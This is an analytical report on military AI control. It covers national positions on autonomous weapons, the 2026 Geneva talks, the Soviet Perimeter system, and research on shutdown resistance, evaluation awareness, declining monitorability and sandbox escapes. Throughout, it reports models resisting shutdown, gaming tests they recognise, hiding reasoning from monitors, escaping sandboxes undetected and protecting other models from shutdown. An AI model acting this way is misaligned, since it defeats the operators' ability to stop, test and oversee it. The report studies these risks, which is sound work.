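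Some Chinese diplomats disagree that the definition is narrow. In interviews for a paper excerpted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they expected rapid technical progress to soon make weapons with no human role possible. If they are right, the definition could matter more in ten years than it does now. Even then, a weapon that learned in unexpected ways and could not be stopped would fall outside the ban if it chose its targets carefully.

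The definition also covers only weapons. According to China's paper, a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy plays no part in killing. The same reasoning would exempt an agent that manages supplies or breaks into computer networks. Chinese and Pentagon weapons rules therefore both leave out the agents that most resemble those in takeover scenarios.

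### The Party's army and its machines

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and political officers serve alongside its commanders to keep it loyal. This gives China's leaders a political reason to reject self-directed agents, as well as the military reasons any commander has. An AI system that pursued its own aims inside the military would be a source of power that the Party did not control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called for AI to remain "secure, reliable, and controllable".

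But the Party could want controllable AI without wanting more people involved in decisions. Torges fears that obedient robots could help a commander stage a coup, but a ruling party might see them as protection against one, because they would carry out orders that a colonel might refuse. The Party's insistence on command is therefore a reason to reject AI that disobeys the leadership, but it could also be a reason to replace officers with machines. Political officers would not necessarily make that safe, because people trained to notice a colonel's wavering loyalty may not know how to look for a hidden objective in software.

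China's military purchases would be better evidence than its diplomats' statements, but Mako points out that China, like other major powers, reveals little about the autonomous weapons it is building. China has a treaty obligation to check whether new weapons are lawful, but discloses very little about how it does this. The state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025 kept the choice of targets for themselves. This fits China's stated policy, but they may have done it for purely practical reasons.

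China supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe", by which it means after governments have agreed on definitions. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution calling for rapid progress towards rules on these weapons. According to Mako, China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against.

### Russia and the decision in Geneva

Russia accepts in principle that people should control autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) includes a paper on how international law applies to these weapons, which Russia submitted to international talks in 2022. However, Russia has sent V2U drones into Ukraine with no radio that would let an operator call them off, and it has worked hard to prevent rules that might forbid this.

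The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Most of the states present wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

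Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then cut back. It gives the most detailed account of the final night, though it appeared in a publication of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied binding rules. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

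The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They gave themselves until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, whether it would prohibit anything, or what kind of human control it would require. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could focus on what it lacked. Because the instrument requires consensus, Russia or the United States can still veto whatever the drafters produce.

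Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was deliberately using up the negotiating time, while American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed a binding treaty and suggested taking five years over a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

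European governments were divided and perhaps undecided. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that in October France and Germany joined 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, which Britain did not support. By the end of the conference, *The Guardian* counted all three among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations without promising to accept a binding result. They also have to plan for a possible war with Russia, and a treaty that Russia refused to join would restrict only their side.

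### Perimeter, a machine for retaliating after the leaders are dead

In the 1980s, accurate missiles on American submarines threatened to reach Moscow within minutes of launch. Soviet planners feared that the country's leaders might die before they could order a response. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985 and was meant to make retaliation possible even if nobody in Moscow survived.

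The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) described how the system worked in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it. A senior official would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, because somebody who could order a counterattack was presumably still alive. If the links had failed, it would give launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Once that person acted, special missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

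People therefore kept two decisions, one to activate the system and one to launch. The machine determined who held the authority to launch. Some accounts give it a larger role. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* includes a study in which former Soviet officials contradict each other. One general described a system that would launch the missiles automatically, while another recalled that the leadership had considered automatic launch and rejected it as too dangerous. Most of the more recent accounts describe a system with a person in the bunker.

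According to a Kirkus review of David Hoffman's history of the period, some senior Soviet officers worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, and pushed for a design that computers would run. Their concern was that a human might fail to carry out the plan, which is the opposite of the usual military complaint about machines.

The duty officer might not have been much of a check anyway. Thompson pictures him alone underground with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched in that position, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

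Perimeter may also have protected human judgment in Moscow. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that it was meant largely to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar appeared to show an attack, they might have had ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and the radar could be wrong. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether any missiles landed, which shows how automating one step in a chain can give people more time at another.

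The United States also built missiles that could broadcast launch orders, and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but according to Thompson it never combined them into a system for automatic retaliation because it feared accidents. Britain dealt with the same problem using almost no technology. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, who would open them only if an attack had destroyed the government.

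These cases show that states facing a similar threat can make different choices about automation. They are weaker evidence that a state can resist pressure from a rival, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so Washington could not have felt obliged to match it. Perimeter also had no aims beyond those its designers gave it. Soviet leaders wanted their orders carried out even if they were killed, and a machine that might replace those orders with its own would have been useless to them.

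### When does it pay to follow a rival?

A simple game with invented numbers can show when rivalry weakens control. Two states each decide whether to keep the ability to stop their military AI or to drop it for the sake of speed and resistance to jamming. A state that drops control alone gains 2 points from its military advantage, and its rival loses 6, because the harm of falling behind in a war is greater than the benefit of getting ahead. If both drop control, neither has an advantage. Suppose any state that drops control also expects to lose 4 points because its own system may malfunction or turn on it. The first number in each cell is state A's score and the second is state B's.

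| | B keeps control | B drops control |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| A drops control | −2, −6 | −4, −4 |

A does best to match B's choice. If B keeps control, keeping it gives A 0 rather than −2, and if B drops control, dropping it gives A −4 rather than −6. Both states prefer the top left cell, where both keep control, and neither has a reason to leave it unilaterally. But fear that the other has dropped control can lead either state to do the same. With these numbers, A should drop control if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B has done so.

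The result depends on how dangerous an uncontrolled system is to its owner.

| Expected cost to the owner | Best reply if the rival keeps control | Best reply if the rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Drop (1 instead of 0) | Drop (−1 instead of −6) |
| 4 points | Keep (0 instead of −2) | Drop (−4 instead of −6) |
| 8 points | Keep (0 instead of −6) | Keep (−6 instead of −8) |

When the penalty for dropping control is only 1 point, both states drop it and score −1 each, although they would have scored 0 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it describes cheap attack drones fairly well. A drone that malfunctions will crash within the hour, so its owner risks little and has reason to drop control whatever the enemy does.

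At 8 points, control is worth keeping even if the rival gives it up. An AI system that could launch nuclear weapons, or that ran an army's whole command network, plausibly fits this case. If an enemy handed its forces to an agent it could not stop, doing the same would add a second danger without removing the first.

Rivalry matters most in the middle row, where long-range swarms or cyber agents might belong. Each side's choice depends on what it believes about the other, so secrecy is harmful even if both sides are careful. A false intelligence report that the enemy had removed its off switches could start a race that neither side wanted.

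Several things could make the pressure worse than the table suggests. A state that expects to be destroyed if it falls behind would count that as a loss of far more than 6 points, and might then accept an uncontrolled system that would lose it 8. The US Navy's sudden turn to unrestricted submarine warfare after Pearl Harbor shows how quickly such calculations can change. States also act on the losses they expect, so if officials wrongly believe that an agent will obey them, they may expect to lose 1 point when they will really lose 8. An uncontrolled system could harm the rival as well, but a state that cares only about its own score would ignore that.

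The game also exaggerates the pressure to give up control, because it treats control as all or nothing. Armies can get most of the speed they want by not waiting for a person to approve each strike. Removing the off switch as well adds little, unless the enemy might jam or hijack the link. A state could match a rival's faster drones and still insist on being able to shut down the agents that plan its campaigns.

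### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nuclear launch is the only area where the United States and China have jointly endorsed human control in an official statement. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Dawn, China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

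The statement defines no terms and provides for no inspections or penalties. In terms of the game, each state should want to keep control of its nuclear weapons whatever the other does, which may be why they could agree on it. The statement could still be useful, since it makes each government a little less likely to suspect the other of automating its nuclear forces. It does not bind Russia, which still has Perimeter.

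The two countries moved on to conventional forces in November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi had called for keeping AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), which makes Bessent's account plausible, but it comes from the American side. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

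The scope of the understanding depends largely on the word "major". A single drone strike would probably not qualify, so both armies remain free to automate the weapons they are under the most pressure to automate. An invasion surely would qualify, but no government was likely to let software start one. Cases in between are uncertain, such as an air defence network that fires on dozens of aircraft in a minute, or a cyber agent that shuts down a port. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because in ordinary usage it covers a person who approves a recommendation in 20 seconds.

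Checking compliance would be difficult even if the terms were clear. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect whether a person approved a launch or whether a command system has a working off switch. Trump and Xi have agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the channel works in a crisis, one government could use it to tell the other that an attack was a malfunction, though the other might not believe it.

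## Can a buyer tell whether an AI system will accept being shut down?

Buyers can select only for what they can observe. An armed force can fairly easily check whether it can cut the power to an AI system. Checking whether the system would stop when told to is much harder, because refusals may be rare and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in service.

In 2025, several leading models sometimes prevented their own shutdown to finish a task. The most obedient models tested in 2026 almost always accepted a stop order that they could verify. But these tests are too small to rule out a refusal rate that would matter to an army with thousands of agents. The written reasoning that monitors read is also becoming less reliable for predicting what a model will do.

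### Why most goals favour staying on

A coding agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish its project if somebody switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point when he says that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically in 2021. Roughly, an agent has many possible futures if it stays on and only one if it shuts down, so most of the goals it might have are easier to achieve if it stays on.

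*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what is true of most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Developers do not pick an agent's goals at random, so they might train an agent whose goals are exceptions. The paper also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat. The theory gives a buyer good reason to test for shutdown resistance, but it cannot predict how often a given model will resist.

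### The off-switch game

One possible solution is an agent that is uncertain about what its user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the human, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is not certain that the plan would benefit her.

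Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan will gain its operator 10 points and a 30% chance that it will lose her 10. Acting immediately is worth 7 minus 3, or 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, and she always allows a good plan and stops a bad one, the average is 7 points. Waiting is worth 3 points more than acting immediately because the robot learns from her decision whether the plan is good.

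The case for waiting is weaker if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3 points, and the robot does better by acting immediately. With these stakes, the robot should wait only if her error rate is lower than the chance it gives of its plan being bad, which is 30% here. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

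An officer who approves targets in 20 seconds might well be wrong more often than a capable agent expects to be, so better agents could have less reason to defer. Developers could make an agent less sure of its user's wishes, but Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful. The off-switch game's result also depends on the robot wanting what is best for the human, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

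### Building an agent that accepts shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for a useful agent that people can stop. The agent must shut down safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, must neither block nor trigger that mechanism itself, and must pursue its objectives effectively the rest of the time.

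In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

It is hard to score shutdown so that an agent will accept it. Suppose a repair agent gets 10 points for finishing a job. If being switched off earns 0, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. If it earns 15, the agent has a reason to alarm its operators so that they switch it off. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working, and any small advantage on either side could change its behaviour.

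The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty is general. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when this means giving up something else they value. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A repair agent trained this way would rather fix nine pumps in a week than eight, but would have no preference between working for a week and stopping after a day. It would therefore have no reason to try to delay a stop order. Researchers have begun trying to train language models this way.

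A buyer who watches an agent shut down in a test cannot easily tell why it complied. An agent that defers because it is uncertain, one that is indifferent to being shut down, and one that is waiting for a better moment to resist could all behave the same way.

### The 2025 experiments and Google DeepMind's reply

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model answered later problems anyway. In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

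Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a drawback for an army, because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule.

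Stricter instructions to allow shutdown mostly reduced resistance. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%, even though one of the stricter prompts gave allowing shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation. It examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setup and concluded that the model had mistaken finishing the problems for its main goal. When the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

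This is persuasive for Gemini but does not explain Grok 4. Palisade accepted that unclear instructions might contribute but thought they could not be the whole explanation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical of Palisade and suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also argues that showing a model would resist shutdown when the result would be an existential catastrophe needs much stronger evidence than showing it resists in some situations.

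An agent that fails to stop because it is confused is still a problem for the operator, but confusion is easier to fix than a hidden aim, since the buyer can often write clearer instructions. Military orders may work against this, because they tend to stress that the mission must succeed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves when prompts didn't stress the goal. They added that businesses' prompts almost never stress the goal.

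Fortune also reports experiments by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. An army that used one agent to supervise another would need to test for this too, since a supervisor that would accept a stop order itself might still fail to stop the other agent.

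### Stop orders that an agent can verify

A military agent also has to tell its commander's stop orders from an enemy's fakes.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by inserting a stop order partway through records of agents doing software work and recording what each model did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from the trusted operator. The tests used 150 tasks or recorded sessions from three collections, with six kinds of stop order at ten points in each, for 63,000 trials across the seven models.

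Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials in one collection, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials in each. The team also ran two smaller sets of tests without the signature check. In one, the stop orders were genuine but the models could not confirm this. In the other, the order was hidden in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the correct response was to continue the task. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, the collection with the most non-compliance.

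| Model | Ignored a genuine order it could verify | Ignored a genuine order it could not verify | Wrongly stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
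| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When orders carried no signature, the models that obeyed genuine orders most readily were also the easiest to fool with fake ones. This supports Torges's recommendation that armed forces authenticate orders cryptographically. Besides blocking enemy orders, authentication may make agents more likely to obey their own side's orders to stop.

A model may confirm that an order to stop is genuine and still not comply. In the collection based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed the order. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work as the reason. When told to stop because its budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to hurry. Compliance also varied with the wording of the order. Qwen ignored 18% of plain requests to stop in these sessions, although models in general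 rarely ignored a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task.

These tests cover only software work, and an agent saying it will terminate does not prove that its process would end. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never giving the shutdown order.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a navy wants to be 95% confident that an agent refuses fewer than 1 in 10,000 stop orders. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no refusals in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so the navy needs about that many without a refusal. If one trial ended in a refusal, the navy would need about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

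Even that may not be good enough. If the navy ran 10,000 agents and each received one stop order a day, a refusal rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about one refusal a day.

Repeating the order would help if refusals were random, because an agent would then almost never refuse twice in a row. But an agent that refused because its work was unfinished might refuse again a minute later. The *ShutdownMod* trials recorded the response to only one order.

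The 63,000 trials in that experiment are also less conclusive than they sound. Each model had about 3,000 trials in each collection, and four models never refused in the collection based on developers' sessions. If those 3,000 trials were independent, they would show that a model's refusal rate was below about 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions. If a model's response depended entirely on the session, there would in effect be 50 independent trials, which can rule out only refusal rates above about 6%. The real upper limit on the refusal rate is somewhere between 0.1% and 6%.

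A navy could buy more computing power and run more trials, but long missions take a lot of computing time to simulate. If each trial took a day, 1,000 copies of the agent would need a month to complete 30,000 trials. An update could change the agent's behaviour and make the results obsolete. Repeating the trials would add to the work of a Pentagon test office whose budget may fall by two-thirds.

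### When a model recognises a test

The calculation assumes that the agent treats a test like a real order. Suppose instead that it recognises 99.9% of tests and always obeys in those, but refuses 1 in 100 orders that it believes are real. In 30,000 tests, it would mistake about 30 for real orders, and there is a 74% chance that it would obey all 30. The navy would probably conclude that the agent refuses fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders. In service, 10,000 such agents would refuse about 100 orders a day if they recognised that the orders were real.

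More tests of the same kind would add information slowly, because a test shows how the agent behaves in service only if the agent mistakes it for a real order.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so nobody outside the company can correct the test results for it.

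According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not properly evaluate the alignment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo gave the model's awareness of being tested as one reason.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were simulated. A military agent that mistook a war for an exercise could be as dangerous as one that disobeyed only in war.

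Testers can make tests harder to recognise. In *ShutdownMod*, two other AI models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their estimates averaged 79% for trials based on developers' sessions, close to the 81% for transcripts of real use, and about 95% or higher for trials based on standard benchmarks. An army could build similar tests from its own secret records, which commercial models are unlikely to have seen in training. But the model being tested might still recognise a test that two other models can't tell from real use.

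Surprise drills would be more realistic because the agents would be doing real work. If the navy gave each of its 10,000 working agents one unannounced stop order a day, it would complete 30,000 trials in three days, but commanders would have to accept the interruptions. An agent with long-term aims might obey in routine work and refuse only when the stakes were high, so some drills would have to take place during important operations, when commanders would least want them.

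### Reasoning that monitors cannot see

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or a second AI model could notice if a model wrote that it was obeying only because it suspected a test. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, the institute reported that monitorability was getting worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

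*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

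The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so roughly 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

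These results show what models can do when asked, but not whether they would do it unprompted. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. According to The Stack, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra also describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that reading this reasoning was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now".

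A model's reasoning may be hard to interpret even when a monitor can read it. OpenAI describes models that speculated so elaborately about what their graders wanted that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

Training adds another difficulty. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might influence the training of future models. Højmark and Newman found this at Apollo Research in transcripts from routine tests, which did not mention training or ask for such reasoning.

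A model that reasons this way could behave well in training to protect its goals from change, then pursue them once in service. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, not a hidden hostile aim. But if a buyer found refusals and asked the developer to train them out, the model could learn to obey only during training. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably grew out of attempts to earn rewards during training. They urge developers to disclose any such reasoning they find, and want researchers to study models throughout training. A military buyer that sees only the finished product would miss most of this evidence unless its contract gave it access to the training records.

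### Cutting the power

An external off switch does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Operators can cut the power to its computers, cancel its passwords or disconnect it from the network. They can test these measures by using them and checking that the agent stops. Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem here, because a circuit breaker works the same way whether or not the agent knows it is being tested.

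An external switch works only if somebody decides to use it, and it reaches only the computers its owner controls, so copies of the system running elsewhere would be unaffected. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Ritika Verma argues that people cannot contain a loss of control they fail to detect, and that their ability to detect one has not kept up with AI's capabilities.

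An agent's willingness to stop matters most when its operators can't switch it off themselves, as with an underwater drone on a month-long mission or an agent hidden in an enemy's network. It is also useful when an abrupt loss of power would do damage, for instance if an agent was halfway through moving a hospital's records.

The Pentagon's published requirements mostly concern external control, meaning whether people can stop a system. Directive 3000.09's tests for unplanned behaviour might expose a model that is unwilling to stop, but the directive does not require a set number of stop orders or any check for models that recognise a test. NSPM-11's steerability requirement comes closer to addressing willingness because it concerns a system's aims. Experiments like *ShutdownMod* test whether a model agrees to stop, but not whether anyone can stop it if it refuses.

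The two kinds of control work best together. If an agent refuses 1 in 10,000 orders and the external switch fails 1 time in 1,000, both would fail together only once in 10 million orders, provided the failures were independent. A navy that gave 10,000 stop orders a day would face an agent it could not stop about once every three years. But an agent that refused to stop might also interfere with the switch if its permissions allowed, in which case the failures would not be independent. A buyer can reduce that risk without knowing anything about the model's motives, by checking that the agent has no access to the systems that control its power, passwords and network connection.

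## Does military demand shape what AI developers build?

A navy can write strict shutdown tests into a contract, but developers will only redesign their models to pass those tests if they want the contract enough. Anthropic now earns so much from other customers that a Pentagon contract alone gives it little reason to redesign its models. The Pentagon has far more influence over drones and weapon software, which companies build to its specifications.

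The Pentagon can also influence AI companies through research money, shared tests and the threat of exclusion. However, it replaced Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over contract terms, and it published no evidence that the new suppliers' models were easier to control.

### How big a customer is the Pentagon?

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to Breaking Defense (2025), each contract would reach $200 million only if the office exercised all its options.

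*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Its Pentagon contract was therefore worth little more than one day's sales, and all four contracts together a little over four days'. By the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The Pentagon agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.12% of run-rate revenue.

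Other customers matter much more. Sacra, a market research firm, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Each supplied about 5% on average, roughly forty times the Pentagon's maximum share.

The contract figures understate the government's importance because they leave out spending by intelligence agencies and purchases through contractors such as Palantir. A $200 million contract would also matter more to a smaller company, and even less to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024.

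Suppose a stricter shutdown requirement made Claude slightly slower on long tasks, and Anthropic's other customers spent 1% less as a result. Anthropic would lose about $810 million a year to keep a contract worth $100 million. It could avoid the loss by making a separate version for the military, but then the requirement would not change the agents it sells to everyone else.

The Pentagon spends more on autonomous weapons and vehicles. Its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. The comparison is rough because not all of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents, and the new Autonomous Warfare Command may want a much larger budget. But most of the request was for aircraft, boats and other vehicles, which need much narrower software than a general-purpose agent.

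The Pentagon can also threaten a company's revenue from other customers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling the company the chips it needs to survive. Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The Pentagon could use a threat like that to press a company to improve its shutdown tests.

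### Buying models that companies trained for someone else

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Agencies may order customised systems or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum is also meant to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which would leave less time to modify each new model before using it.

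A developer first trains a general-purpose model on a huge body of text and other data, then rewards it for completing tasks such as fixing software. The second stage can teach the model habits, such as treating a stop order as a reason to hurry, and it already has them when the Pentagon receives it. The Pentagon can put the model on a closed network, connect it to military data, write standing instructions and restrict its permissions. These measures limit what the model can do but mostly don't change its habits.

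Further training can improve or worsen a model's dispositions. GPT-4o began giving harmful advice after researchers trained it to write insecure code, so an agency that trained a model on secret cyber operations could make it less trustworthy. An agency could also train a model to obey verified stop orders by rewarding it when it does. But the agency would have to repeat this training for each new model and compete with AI companies for the experts to do it.

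A buyer has more freedom to retrain an open-source model but less influence over its original developer. If the Navy downloads a model for free, the developer loses no sale when the Navy rejects it.

### Weapons built to order

Military demand strongly shapes what a drone maker builds when its main customer is an army, but that demand does not always favour human control. The army can require a two-way radio, a time limit, an automatic abort and a record of every target considered, and refuse to pay if any of them is missing. It can also order a drone with no radio at all, as the later V2Us suggest.

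The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) drew a similar line between two kinds of military software. It classed software as "warfighting" if few commercial products existed for the job or if they weren't reliable or fast enough. It put weapon guidance and electronic warfare in this category, and grouped logistics, medicine and office work with commercial software. One system could contain both kinds. On an Aegis warship, the Pentagon might order custom software to control the weapons but buy commercial software to manage data and generate the displays.

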